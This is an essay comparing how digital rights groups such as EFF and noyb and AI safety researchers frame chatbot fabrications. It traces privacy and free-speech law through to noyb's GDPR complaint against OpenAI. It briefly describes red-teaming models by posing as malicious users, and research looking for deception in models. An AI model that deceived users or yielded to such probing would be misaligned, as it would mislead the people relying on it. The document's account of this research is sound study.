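# Why digital rights advocates and AI safety researchers frame chatbot harms differently

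## The two communities and the failure they both describe

Digital rights advocacy is organised work to protect privacy, free expression and due process in digital technology, mainly through lawsuits, complaints to regulators and lobbying. AI safety research is the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI systems, and the part most relevant here grew out of concern about systems too powerful for people to control. Chatbots are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer typed questions in fluent prose. Both communities object when a chatbot makes something up and states it as fact. Advocates usually describe this as a wrong done to a person, while safety researchers usually describe it as a defect in how the model learned to behave. They therefore blame different things and ask for different remedies.

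### Digital rights groups

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), in San Francisco, has taken technology cases to court since 1990. In 2025, it filed 46 amicus briefs (legal arguments that an outsider submits in someone else's case), according to its *2025 Annual Report*. It also represented plaintiffs, including federal workers and their unions suing over the US government's handling of personnel records. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), founded in 1994, works more on laws and policies in Washington. European Digital Rights (EDRi), in Brussels, coordinates a network of more than 60 organisations, including EFF, and lobbies the EU institutions on their behalf.

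Another EDRi member, noyb in Vienna, is a clear example of the legal method. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, allows a non-profit to represent an individual whose data a company has misused. noyb finds such a person and files a complaint with a national data protection authority, which has to investigate and decide. If the authority stalls or rules against the complainant, noyb goes to a national court, which can refer questions of interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records 21 new complaints that year and 460 still pending. The process is slow. A complaint filed in January 2019 about YouTube's refusal to hand over a user's data did not produce a decision until August 2025.

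noyb also explains how it picks its cases. It wants large companies, practices that affect many people, and a high chance of winning, because donors pay for the losses and a lost case can set the cause back. That seems sensible for a group of twenty people, but it has a side effect. An injury that fits an existing legal right and comes with a willing complainant gets a hearing, and one spread thinly over millions of users, with no rule that clearly covers it, is much harder to take up.

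Digital rights groups draw their funding from different sources. noyb had an income of €1.56 million in 2025, about three quarters of it from supporting members' fees and single donations. It also accepts some government money, from the City of Vienna and an Austrian ministry. EFF, which accepts no government money, took in $33.2 million in its 2023–24 financial year, including $19.2 million from individuals, according to its *Annual Report*. Its income was unusually high that year because $11.7 million of the individual money came from legacy gifts. Foundations supplied 72% of EDRi's €2.47 million in 2025 and companies another 17%, according to EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), with €250,000 coming from Vodafone Germany alone. The MacArthur Foundation's *Center for Democracy and Technology* records a grant to CDT of $900,000 over three years from 2026, for general operations as it continues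 its work on AI.

### AI safety researchers

*The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) describes the AI safety community as a loose set of people with shared worries, from computer scientists to law professors, many of whom arrived through effective altruism. That movement began in Oxford around 2010 as an attempt to reason carefully about where charity does the most good. Some people in the safety community work at the companies that build the models. Others work at independent non-profits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, which run experiments on models, or Epoch AI, which tracks how capable models are becoming.

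AI safety researchers' daily work has little in common with litigation. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) surveys the field. Some of the work is theoretical argument about which harms to expect. More of it is measurement. Researchers write tests for dangerous abilities, pose as malicious users to see what a model will give away (red-teaming), or trace the calculations inside a model to learn how it reached an output. They also try to change models by filtering the text they learn from or altering how they learn. One such proposal, called debate, has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, in the hope that a person who could not have checked the original answer can still tell which side defended it successfully. The work usually produces a paper, a test or a training method, none of which requires a complainant or binds a company to anything.

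People in AI safety also lobby. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts 45 organisations in policy, governance and advocacy, with the equivalent of 489 full-time staff. The two communities therefore don't divide neatly into lawyers and engineers, though that division does fit the people who have written most about false statements.

AI safety funding is far larger and more concentrated than digital rights funding. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grant-makers, the biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. These sums cover many grantees, so they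 can't be compared directly with one organisation's income. But Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research alone, which is more per year than EFF received in its high-income year. Some grantees have reduced their dependence on a single funder. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), for example, lists Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund alongside Coefficient. Still, noyb could probably survive losing any one donor, while the safety field might shrink badly without Coefficient.

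Whether a chatbot's false statement is a "safety" problem depends on who is using the word. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour a broad definition that includes any research aimed at reducing harm from AI. They also show that people in the field often act on a narrower one, which centres on catastrophe from future systems and treats misinformation, bias and privacy as peripheral or outside the field. Under the narrower definition, a made-up answer is peripheral if it is treated as misinformation, but close to central if it is treated as evidence that developers cannot reliably make a model do what they intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. Alignment researchers mostly study made-up answers for the second reason.

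### AI ethics, and the people in between

A third community, AI ethics, is often grouped with one of these two. It focuses on fairness, accountability and the social harms that AI causes now. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, names among the community's leading figures Safiya Umoja Noble; Timnit Gebru, whom Google dismissed from its AI ethics team; and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. The essay sides with the ethicists and calls the safety camp "doomsayers", so it is a poor guide to what safety researchers think, but it clearly describes the ethicists' concerns: policing tools that harm people of color most, software that marks down women's CVs, and the badly paid contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI.

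In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) expresses the ethicists' complaint about safety research as the question "safety for whom?" Safety researchers talk about risk to humanity in general, while ethicists document harms to particular groups. Ethicists also differ from digital rights advocates, though less. If a face-recognition system misidentifies Black women more often than white men, an ethicist will start with the disparity. A privacy lawyer may object just as strongly to a system that identifies everyone perfectly.

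Some people and groups move between the two communities. The Hindu recounts that Encode, a youth organisation, grew out of the 2020 campaign against California's Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with an algorithm that scored defendants' risk. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, was 15 at the time. A year later, The Star's *‘Adults have failed’* (2021) called Encode a "youth digital rights group" and reported that it was turning to privacy in schools. By May 2026, Revanur was telling Qureshi (2026) in a podcast interview that Encode wanted to "build power for the cause of AI safety", and she counted SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, among its victories. Encode brought its advocacy methods to the new cause, and filed an amicus brief against OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit. Its funders also come from both communities. Its *Donate* page names the Survival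 and Flourishing Fund and the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, and rules out money from corporations and from executives of the leading AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gave a further $250,000 (*Encode*, 2025).

On the academic side, Kirk-Giannini has co-written work on the risks that advanced AI systems would themselves pose. He and Harding now argue that researchers on bias and privacy belong in the same discipline and political conversations as researchers who study those risks.

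### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set those numbers in stages.

In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At each point it assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the word that did come next. After trillions of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Its parameters also come to encode many facts, because facts help with prediction. That Paris is the capital of France, for example, helps to predict sentences about Paris. A fact that appears thousands of times affects the parameters much more than one that appears once, which may have almost no effect.

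After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the developer uses their preferences to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that this method is useful because, on complex language tasks, people find it easier to judge answers than to write good ones. Developers now also train models on problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and code.

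When someone uses the finished chatbot, the company running it puts a system prompt before the user's message. This is a set of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that might set the tone or forbid some topics. The model then writes its reply piece by piece, predicting each piece from all the text so far. Sometimes the software also runs a web search and adds passages from the results to that text. These passages are a better source than the model's memory, but the model can misread a page, and the page can be wrong.

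In an invented example of how this can go wrong, a man looking for a dentist asks a chatbot about Ines Halloran, who practises in a small town and has almost no online presence. Without running a search, the chatbot replies that the dental board suspended her licence in 2019 for billing insurers for work she never did. None of this happened, and no website has ever claimed it did. But once the reply reaches "suspended her licence in", a year has to follow, and the model was trained on many similar sentences. Suppose it gives 2019 a probability of one in five and spreads the rest over other years. The software then picks 2019, and the man sees the date with no sign that the model gave it such a low probability.

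### What counts as confident fabrication

The claim that Halloran was suspended is a confident fabrication, a false statement that a chatbot makes up and presents as fact. Most people call this a hallucination. A short story about a crooked dentist, written on request, would not qualify because the chatbot doesn't present it as fact. A reply saying that the chatbot could find no reliable information about Halloran would not qualify either.

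A lie requires a speaker who thinks the statement is false and means to deceive. It is an open question whether a language model thinks anything, and some safety researchers do look for deception in models. But a model can also fabricate claims without any intent to deceive, by predicting text from little evidence.

If a local blog had wrongly reported the suspension and the chatbot had repeated it, that would be a copied error. The chatbot's sentence might be identical, but there would be a blogger to complain to and a page to correct. In practice the distinction is blurry, because a model may also attach one real dentist's suspension to another's name. A reader who sees only the answer usually cannot tell which of these errors has occurred.

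Disinformation is false content that someone spreads in order to deceive. If a rival dentist had used the chatbot to write fake news stories about Halloran, the intent to deceive would be the rival's. The man in the example has no such intent, so if he believes the answer and warns his neighbours, he is spreading misinformation, which is false content spread without intent to deceive.

### Four questions

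A frame, in the sense used from here on, is an account of a problem that answers four questions:

1. Who is harmed?
2. What went wrong?
3. Who answers for it?
4. What fixes it?

A data protection lawyer would see Halloran as the person harmed, even if she never learns why a patient stayed away. The failure, in this view, is that a company's product attached a false accusation to her name. The company is accountable to her, and the remedy is to correct or erase the statement, perhaps with compensation and a fine.

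An alignment researcher would probably begin with the man who asked and everyone else who relies on the same model. The researcher would trace the fault to training that led the model to make a specific accusation without grounds. The researcher would hold the developer responsible too, but because it can change the model, and may have no view on what it owes Halloran. The fix is a model that answers "I don't know" when it lacks the information, along with tests showing that it does so even for dentists no one had specifically checked.

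Neither set of answers represents everyone in its community. An ethicist might want to know whether chatbots invent such things more often about people with foreign names. A digital rights lawyer concerned mainly with free expression could object to the privacy lawyer's remedy, since a company that fears a legal claim over every person its chatbot names may stop it from discussing people, including those the public has good reason to ask about.

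## Where digital rights advocacy gets its idea of harm

The privacy lawyer wants a company to erase a false sentence about Ines Halloran, and the free-expression lawyer worries about what the company will do next. They may well work for the same organisation, but they draw on legal traditions that grew up separately. The privacy lawyer's tradition began in the early 1970s with concern about the files that governments and companies were moving onto computers. The free-expression lawyer's began in 1990, after the US Secret Service raided a publisher of role-playing games.

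### The wrong file

In 1972, the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare asked a committee to find out what harm computerised records might do to people, and how to prevent it. The members included lawyers, state legislators, data-processing managers and Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who had written ELIZA, an early chatbot, in the 1960s. By their own account, most of the members felt little urgency when they began, before they heard more than 100 witnesses.

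HEW's July 1973 report *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* describes the National Driver Register, a federal list of people who had lost their licence in some state. Before the register existed, state officials wrote to other states only about suspicious applicants. Once checking became easy, most states checked every applicant against the register. The computer produced about 5,000 possible matches a day, clerks cut those to about 500, and the register's operators estimated that a quarter of the 500 were wrong. So about 125 people a day might have to prove that their licence had not been taken away. At least one state put the whole burden of proof on the applicant.

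In the FBI's criminal records system, a police department could enter an arrest and never report how the case ended. Even if the department reported the outcome later, the FBI had no way to tell everyone who had already seen the arrest. In some states, those people included employers and the boards that license plumbers and barbers.

In both examples, someone makes a decision about a person from a record, and the record is wrong or incomplete. The committee thought that the person might never discover the cause. It therefore proposed five principles, and most of the later ones depend on the first two, since nobody can correct a file they don't know about:

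1. No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
2. People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it.
3. They must be able to stop an organisation from reusing, without their consent, information it obtained for another purpose.
4. They must be able to correct or amend a record about themselves.
5. The organisation must make sure the data are reliable enough for their intended use, and take precautions against misuse.

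These became known as the fair information practices. Credit bureaus already had a duty of accuracy. Since 1970, the Fair Credit Reporting Act had required them to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy" and to delete any disputed item they could not verify. The committee wanted to extend that kind of duty to every automated system that organisations used to make decisions about individuals, so that records would be accurate enough for those decisions to be fair.

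The HEW committee also explained that, under this duty, a mistake in one person's record would itself be evidence of a violation, so an organisation would have to care about isolated errors as much as recurring ones. Judged by its error rate, a register that gets 99.9% of drivers right may be a good one, but under this rule a driver whose record is wrong still has a grievance.

Each organisation would also have to name one person responsible for the system, so that people with complaints would not be passed from office to office. People could sue for damages, including punitive damages. The committee rejected a federal regulator for all such systems because it thought one would be complicated and costly, and that the public would probably not support it.

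Congress adopted part of the plan in the Privacy Act of 1974, which gave people the right to inspect their records at federal agencies and have errors corrected (Creative Computing, 1976). But the Act did not extend those rights to companies' files in general, and the United States has never passed the general code for private organisations that the committee wanted.

### From principle to enforceable right

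European governments went further, drawing partly on their own work. The HEW committee had itself read reports from Canada, Britain and Sweden. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had been studying the problem since 1968 and passed resolutions on electronic data banks in 1973 and 1974. Its *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) traces the convention's accuracy rule to those resolutions. By the end of the 1970s, seven of the Council's member states had general data protection laws.

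Two international texts then fixed the vocabulary. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published advisory guidelines in September 1980. Its *Recommendation of the Council Concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980) says personal data should be accurate, complete and up to date "to the extent necessary" for their purpose. The experts who drafted the guidelines explained that this would often depend on whether an error could harm the person. Someone who successfully challenged data could have them erased, rectified, completed or amended, and the experts called the right to see and challenge data perhaps the most important safeguard. They placed responsibility on the "data controller", the party that decides what the data contain and how to use them, even if a contractor runs the computers.

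The second text, the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing*, followed in January 1981. Lawyers call it Convention 108. Article 5 requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". On a plain reading, "where necessary" now limits only the duty to update, not the duty to be accurate. Article 8 adds a right to have data rectified or erased if an organisation has broken the rules. The convention bound the states that ratified it, but individuals could not rely on it directly and had to wait for their own parliaments to legislate.

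The EU passed a directive on the subject in 1995, which also needed national laws to put it into effect. Its replacement, the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has applied directly in every member state since May 2018. The GDPR's accuracy principle repeats the eight words of Convention 108 and adds a duty to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Whether data counts as inaccurate depends partly on the purpose it is used for, which restores the 1980 qualification in a different clause. The larger change is in enforcement. If a company refuses a correction, the person affected can now complain and appeal as noyb does, and the authority can fine the company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the accuracy principle.

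All of these rules were written for stored records that someone can read and compare with the facts, and they work less well on guesses. Häuselmann and Custers (2024) point out in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* that people who want a correction must bring objectively verifiable evidence of what the right data would be. Such evidence is hard to provide when the company's data are a prediction or a judgement about someone's emotional state. Halloran could at least produce a letter from the dental board. noyb's complaints about chatbots would later raise the question of whether the company could then find anything to correct.

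### Raids and source code

In early 1990, Secret Service agents were looking for copies of a BellSouth document about the 911 system. They suspected that an employee of Steve Jackson Games, a small publisher in Austin, Texas, had received one. The agents took the firm's computers and the drafts of a forthcoming game. According to Steve Jackson Games' *Formation documents and mission statement for the EFF* (1990), they believed the game was a training manual for computer crime. By EFF's account, they found no copy of the BellSouth document and never charged the firm. Meanwhile, Jackson laid off nearly half his staff. When he got the computers back, he found that someone had read and deleted the private messages that customers had left for one another on the firm's bulletin board.

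Jackson could not find a civil liberties group that understood the technology well enough to help. That July, three people set up EFF to take cases like his: Mitch Kapor, who had founded the software company Lotus; John Perry Barlow, a rancher and Grateful Dead lyricist; and John Gilmore, an early employee of Sun Microsystems. Newspapers reported that they were defending hackers. Barlow later called this an "irritating misrepresentation" and wrote that they cared more about the Constitution.

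At the launch, the lawyers argued by analogy with print. One compared taking Jackson's bulletin board to seizing the presses of the New York Times. Prosecutors had charged Craig Neidorf, a student, with fraud for publishing a digest of the 911 document in his electronic newsletter, and his lawyer compared the case to prosecuting a newspaper over the Pentagon Papers. The government dropped the charges later that month, after the defence showed that much the same information was on public sale for about $13. In 1993, a federal court ruled for Jackson. EFF credits his case with establishing that email deserves at least as much protection as a telephone call. This slightly overstates the result, since an appeals court held in 1994 that seizing stored, unread email was not an "interception" under the wiretapping law.

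EFF's second big case concerned encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department classed it as a munition and told him he needed a licence to "export" the source code, the academic paper describing the method, or even instructions in English. Putting the code online counted as export. Bernstein sued with EFF's help, and in 1996 a federal district court held that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment.

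The government appealed and lost again in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a two-to-one decision by the federal appeals court for the western states. The majority objected mainly to the licensing system. Officials could refuse permission whenever they thought publication might conflict with national security or foreign policy. Once an application went to the President, there was no deadline for a decision, and no court could review the final one. The majority reasoned that people facing such open-ended power will censor themselves even if no official abuses it. On whether code is speech, they noted that programmers write source code for other people to read and use it to express ideas. Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) records that the court also stressed that not all software is expression.

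Advocates still cite the 1999 opinion, but it is not a binding precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it that September in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999) so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened its export rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. EFF attributes the change to the lawsuit. The lawsuit probably helped, but software companies had also been lobbying for years against rules that cost them foreign sales.

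The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), CDT and Privacy International all joined an amicus brief on Bernstein's side. Privacy and free-speech advocates could easily agree on encryption because it protects private messages and lets people speak without the state listening. The case also left EFF with a strong objection to any rule requiring official permission to publish software. That objection is relevant to open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

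### Why hosts got immunity

On February 8, 1996, President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act, which included the Communications Decency Act. The latter made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online, or to display "patently offensive" material where they could see it. Barlow (1996) responded from Davos the same day with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. He told the governments of the industrial world that they had no sovereignty online and no moral right to rule there, and that its inhabitants would deal with real wrongs by their own means. Under his signature, he quoted Thomas Jefferson's line that only error needs the support of government and truth can stand by itself.

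Thousands of websites copied the declaration. Twenty years later, Quartz published *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace*, while Boing Boing (2016) noted, more sympathetically, that the text survived as both an inspiration and a straw man. The declaration is a poor guide to what the organisations did next. Barlow denied that governments had authority over the internet, but EFF, EPIC and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked a government court to strike down the law.

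The challengers won *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). The Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect children by suppressing so much speech that adults had a right to send and receive. It also gave online speech the same protection as print, rather than treating the internet like broadcasting, which the government may regulate more heavily. The government had argued that websites could comply with the law by checking visitors' ages, for instance by asking for a credit card. The Court answered that most non-commercial sites could not afford to do this, and the trial court had found that the checks would shut out adults without a card. Digital rights groups have made versions of both points about age checks ever since.

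The ruling left Section 230 of the same Act in place, and that section has mattered far more. It deals with an old problem in defamation law. A newspaper that prints a false accusation is liable as if it had made the accusation itself, while a bookshop is usually liable only if it knew, or should have known, what was in the book. In *Smith v. California* (1959), a case about obscene books, the Supreme Court warned that under a stricter rule, a bookseller would stock only what he had had time to inspect, and the public would lose access to many lawful books.

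American courts applied these categories to online services, with the odd result that a service could reduce its legal risk by moderating nothing. In 1991, a New York federal court treated CompuServe as a bookshop because it did not review what appeared on its forums. In 1995, a state court treated its rival Prodigy as a newspaper because Prodigy screened messages for offensive language. Prodigy therefore faced liability for an anonymous user's post accusing a brokerage firm, Stratton Oakmont, of fraud.

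Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to remove that incentive. Its central clause bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A second clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The protection has exceptions, including federal criminal law and copyright. It also applies only to words that come from someone else, so whether it covers a chatbot's own sentences is disputed.

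The case for immunity rests on how a host would behave without it. A large service cannot investigate millions of posts. Suppose someone complains that one of them is defamatory. If the service keeps the post, it may owe damages if it is wrong, and it will have to pay lawyers even if it is right. If it deletes the post, it loses almost nothing, since one comment is worth very little to it. The service will therefore tend to delete the post whether or not it is true, and people who want to hide true criticism will learn to complain. A cautious host would have deleted an accurate warning about Stratton Oakmont, which really was defrauding investors. Its founder, Jordan Belfort, pleaded guilty in 1999.

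The argument is strongest for a host that cannot tell which posts are false, but complete immunity also protects a host that has good evidence and does nothing. Danielle Citron, a law professor who studies online abuse, has argued that services should keep their immunity only if they take reasonable steps against unlawful uses that cause serious harm. Under European law since 2000, a host generally loses its protection if it knows about illegal content and fails to act quickly. European advocates therefore spend much of their time on the details of complaint procedures, while American advocates tend to defend the immunity itself.

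### The organisations

EFF's first big grant, of $275,000, went to the civil liberties project of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, whose Washington office Marc Rotenberg directed. In 1994, Rotenberg turned that work into EPIC, which concentrates on privacy. CDT came out of a dispute over EFF's tactics the same year. EFF's Washington staff had negotiated over a bill that required telephone companies to make their networks easy to wiretap. They won some privacy protections, but many supporters thought EFF should have opposed the bill outright. Jerry Berman, who had led the negotiations, left to found CDT, and EFF soon moved to San Francisco. CDT is still generally more willing than EFF to work on the text of a law it dislikes.

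European groups organised later and had more data protection law to work with. Ten organisations from seven countries founded EDRi in Berlin in 2002. One of its members, Digital Rights Ireland, brought a case that led the EU's Court of Justice in 2014 to strike down a law requiring telecoms companies to store records of everyone's calls and messages. Access Now began in 2009 by helping Iranians get around censorship after that year's disputed election. It is now an international group that also runs a security helpline for activists and journalists.

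noyb grew out of one man's request to see his file. In 2011, the Austrian law student Max Schrems asked Facebook for the data it held on him and received more than 1,200 pages, including messages he thought he had deleted. His complaints eventually brought down two agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States. He founded noyb in 2017, and it filed its first complaints the day the GDPR took effect. The HEW committee would have recognised the method, although it had expected individuals to go to court rather than to a regulator.

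### Algorithms and faces

During the 2010s, many of these groups shifted their attention from stored records to the inferences that computers made from them. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined software that US courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend. It found that, among those who did not reoffend, the software had labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Researchers later proved that no scoring system can meet both standards of fairness when the two sets of defendants reoffend at different rates, except in unrealistic cases such as perfect prediction.

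The HEW committee had raised this concern in 1973, before the software existed, when it warned against assuming that one member of a "high risk" group would behave as statistics predicted for the group as a whole. It suggested letting people find out that they had been put in such a group and contest the label, but doubted that a lone individual would have much success. The GDPR offers somewhat more protection by restricting decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone.

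Facial recognition brought back the problem of the driver register in a worse form. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family because software had matched a shop's security footage to his old driving licence photo. The ACLU took up his case. Digital rights groups sought bans, not only better software. EFF had already supported San Francisco's 2019 ban on city agencies' use of the technology, and in 2020 EDRi and its allies began a campaign for an EU-wide ban on biometric mass surveillance.

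The accuracy principle gives no grounds for objecting to a system that correctly identifies everyone at a demonstration. But the objection is consistent with the rest of the 1973 report, which held that organisations could hurt people even with accurate data in well-kept records. This is why digital rights groups are often unimpressed when a company promises to make fewer mistakes. They also want to know whether it should be collecting the data or making the decision at all.

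### What advocates learned to look for

Both traditions trained advocates to begin with someone who can describe what happened to them. The law usually requires such a person, as noyb's choice of cases shows, and personal stories also work well in public. Steve Jackson told the press conference at EFF's launch, "I am a horror story." Advocates then look for the organisation responsible, which privacy laws make easier by requiring every system to have a controller. The HEW committee had a broader reason for wanting someone to be responsible. It observed that people in a small town may know all about one another but can also identify anyone who behaves irresponsibly, while someone harmed by a bad record may have nobody to confront.

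Advocates' suspicion of identity checks also comes from concerns about both privacy and free speech. The HEW committee opposed giving every American a standard identification number because organisations could use it to link separate files and track people. It wanted people to have a legal right to withhold their Social Security number unless federal law required them to disclose it. Free-speech lawyers added that people who must identify themselves may decide not to read or speak at all. A bill requiring chatbot companies to verify users' ages therefore faces both objections, and its sponsors can answer one without resolving the other.

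The third habit is scepticism about predictions of what technology will soon do. In 1973, the HEW committee saw no evidence that anyone could build a computer capable of "taking over" anything it had not been programmed to take over. It was more concerned that managers were leaving questions of social policy to technicians. At EFF's launch, Kapor likewise compared the panic over hackers to the film *Forbidden Planet*, in which the monsters come from a scientist's own mind. EFF's stated aim was to stop officials from trampling First Amendment rights in an overreaction to "real or imaginary threats".

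Advocates had good reason to think this way, because in the cases of the $13 document and the arms-control rules on Snuffle, officials had predicted serious danger and used the prediction to restrict what people could publish. But the scepticism was selective. Barlow expected the internet to produce a "civilization of the Mind", a forecast at least as bold as any the Secret Service made. Sceptics can also be wrong about their own subject, as the HEW committee was when it doubted that anyone could justify the cost of combining scattered records into a dossier on nearly everybody. Data brokers now sell such dossiers. The committee's advice held up better than its forecast because the safeguards it recommended did not depend on such a dossier existing.

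### One false post, two answers

The two traditions disagree most directly about false statements. The privacy laws require whoever keeps a false record to correct it. Free-speech lawyers may still think the government should leave a false statement alone, since a power to remove falsehoods is also a power to decide what is true. US law lets people sue for defamation but makes it hard for them to win, especially if they are public officials, because people who fear being sued over an honest mistake will also keep quiet about true things.

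The HEW committee wrote that privacy could easily collide with free speech and freedom of the press. Convention 108 allowed exceptions to protect other people's rights, and the Council of Europe's commentary gave press freedom as an example. Article 85 of the GDPR requires each member state to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression in its own law. Ireland's provision limits the right to correct data where the two conflict, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The right to rectification*. The strength of a person's claim against a false publication can therefore depend on the country.

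Two cases with similar facts ended very differently. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the dead. It told buyers to call Ken at the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with it. Zeran was soon getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to the company, which took the post down, but more appeared. He never found out who was responsible, so he sued America Online for acting too slowly.

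A federal appeals court ruled against Zeran in 1997, holding that Section 230 protected the company even after it knew the post was false. The court reasoned that if a complaint were enough to make a host liable, anyone could get a post removed by complaining. That reasoning is sound within its limits, but the ruling left Zeran with nobody to hold responsible.

In 2018, an anonymous user of a Romanian website posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia, which ran the site, removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. In December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Russmedia was a controller of the woman's data and could not use the immunity for hosts to avoid its duties under the GDPR. Before publishing an advertisement with such sensitive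 data, a site like this must check whether the advertiser is the person it describes. If the advertiser is someone else, the site must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has explicitly consented.

Unlike Zeran, the Romanian woman was able to hold a company responsible for the false statement. But to comply, a site has to screen advertisements before they appear and find out who is placing them, two of the things EFF and its allies had gone to court in 1996 to prevent.

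## Fabrication treated as inaccurate personal data

Russmedia had to answer under the GDPR for a false advertisement that a stranger had written. When a chatbot invents an accusation, the company's own software is the source. Privacy lawyers therefore tend to see fabrication as an easier case than hosting. Their argument is strong in theory, but regulators have been very slow to rule on it.

### From a false sentence to a legal claim

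The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The information need not be true; otherwise, a right to correct it would make little sense. The sentence about Ines Halloran's suspended licence names her and describes something she supposedly did, so it is personal data about her. The law applies even though nobody had put the suspension in a file beforehand, because it covers almost anything a company does with personal data, including generating a sentence and showing it to someone.

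According to noyb, the controller for ChatGPT is OpenAI, which trained the model and runs the service. The man who typed Halloran's name chose the subject but did not control how the software would answer.

The accuracy principle obliges OpenAI, as a controller, to take every reasonable step against inaccurate data, even if nobody complains. The company must also be able to show that it does. Halloran has the right to ask for a copy of the data and any available information about its source (Article 15), to have errors corrected (Article 16) and, in some circumstances, to have the data erased (Article 17).

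Halloran would not have to prove that OpenAI meant to harm her, or that the man believed what he read. OpenAI could best argue that it has taken the "reasonable" steps available, since no developer can yet stop a language model from ever making things up. A privacy lawyer would answer that refusing to answer questions about people is one of those steps.

### A wrong date of birth

noyb first tried this argument on about the least dramatic false statement imaginable. On 29 April 2024, it complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Meyer (2024), in *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’*, reported that Max Schrems, noyb's founder, had confirmed that he was the complainant.

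ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for Schrems. According to the complaint, his real one was not online. The model therefore had no page to copy, and it guesses in such cases because of how developers train it. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) objected that ChatGPT guessed instead of telling users that it didn't have the data.

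Schrems asked OpenAI for a copy of his data and for the date to be corrected or erased. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could filter answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him, which it argued would interfere with the public's right to be informed about a public figure. By noyb's account, OpenAI also failed to disclose what data it processed about him, where the data came from or who had received it.

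OpenAI had a point about the filter. Schrems's lawsuits changed how companies send data across the Atlantic, so people have good reason to ask about him, and a free-expression lawyer would dislike a remedy that removed him from ChatGPT altogether. But the public gains nothing from a wrong birthday, so OpenAI's argument is only evidence that its filter was too crude. noyb's lawyer Maartje de Graaf replied, "The technology has to follow the legal requirements, not the other way around." In her view, a company that cannot produce accurate results about individuals is not allowed to use its system to generate data about them.

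Taken literally, that would stop every current chatbot from discussing any living person, but noyb's requests were narrower. It asked the data protection authority to investigate how OpenAI ensures accuracy, order the company to answer the access request and comply with the GDPR, and impose a fine.

Correcting the date would also have required OpenAI to obtain the real one, which was not online, and ChatGPT could then have given it to anyone who asked. An answer that admitted ignorance would probably have served Schrems better. Alignment researchers want such answers too, but for every question the model can't answer.

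The complaint then moved slowly between authorities. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the Austrian authority attempted a settlement in May 2024 and warned that it would otherwise send the file to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment. In June, OpenAI answered Schrems's access request, but noyb still thought the answer was incomplete. In September, the Austrian authority decided that it did not have sole authority over the case. By January 2025, the file had reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), and the complaint was still pending more than 18 months after noyb filed it.

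### An invented murderer

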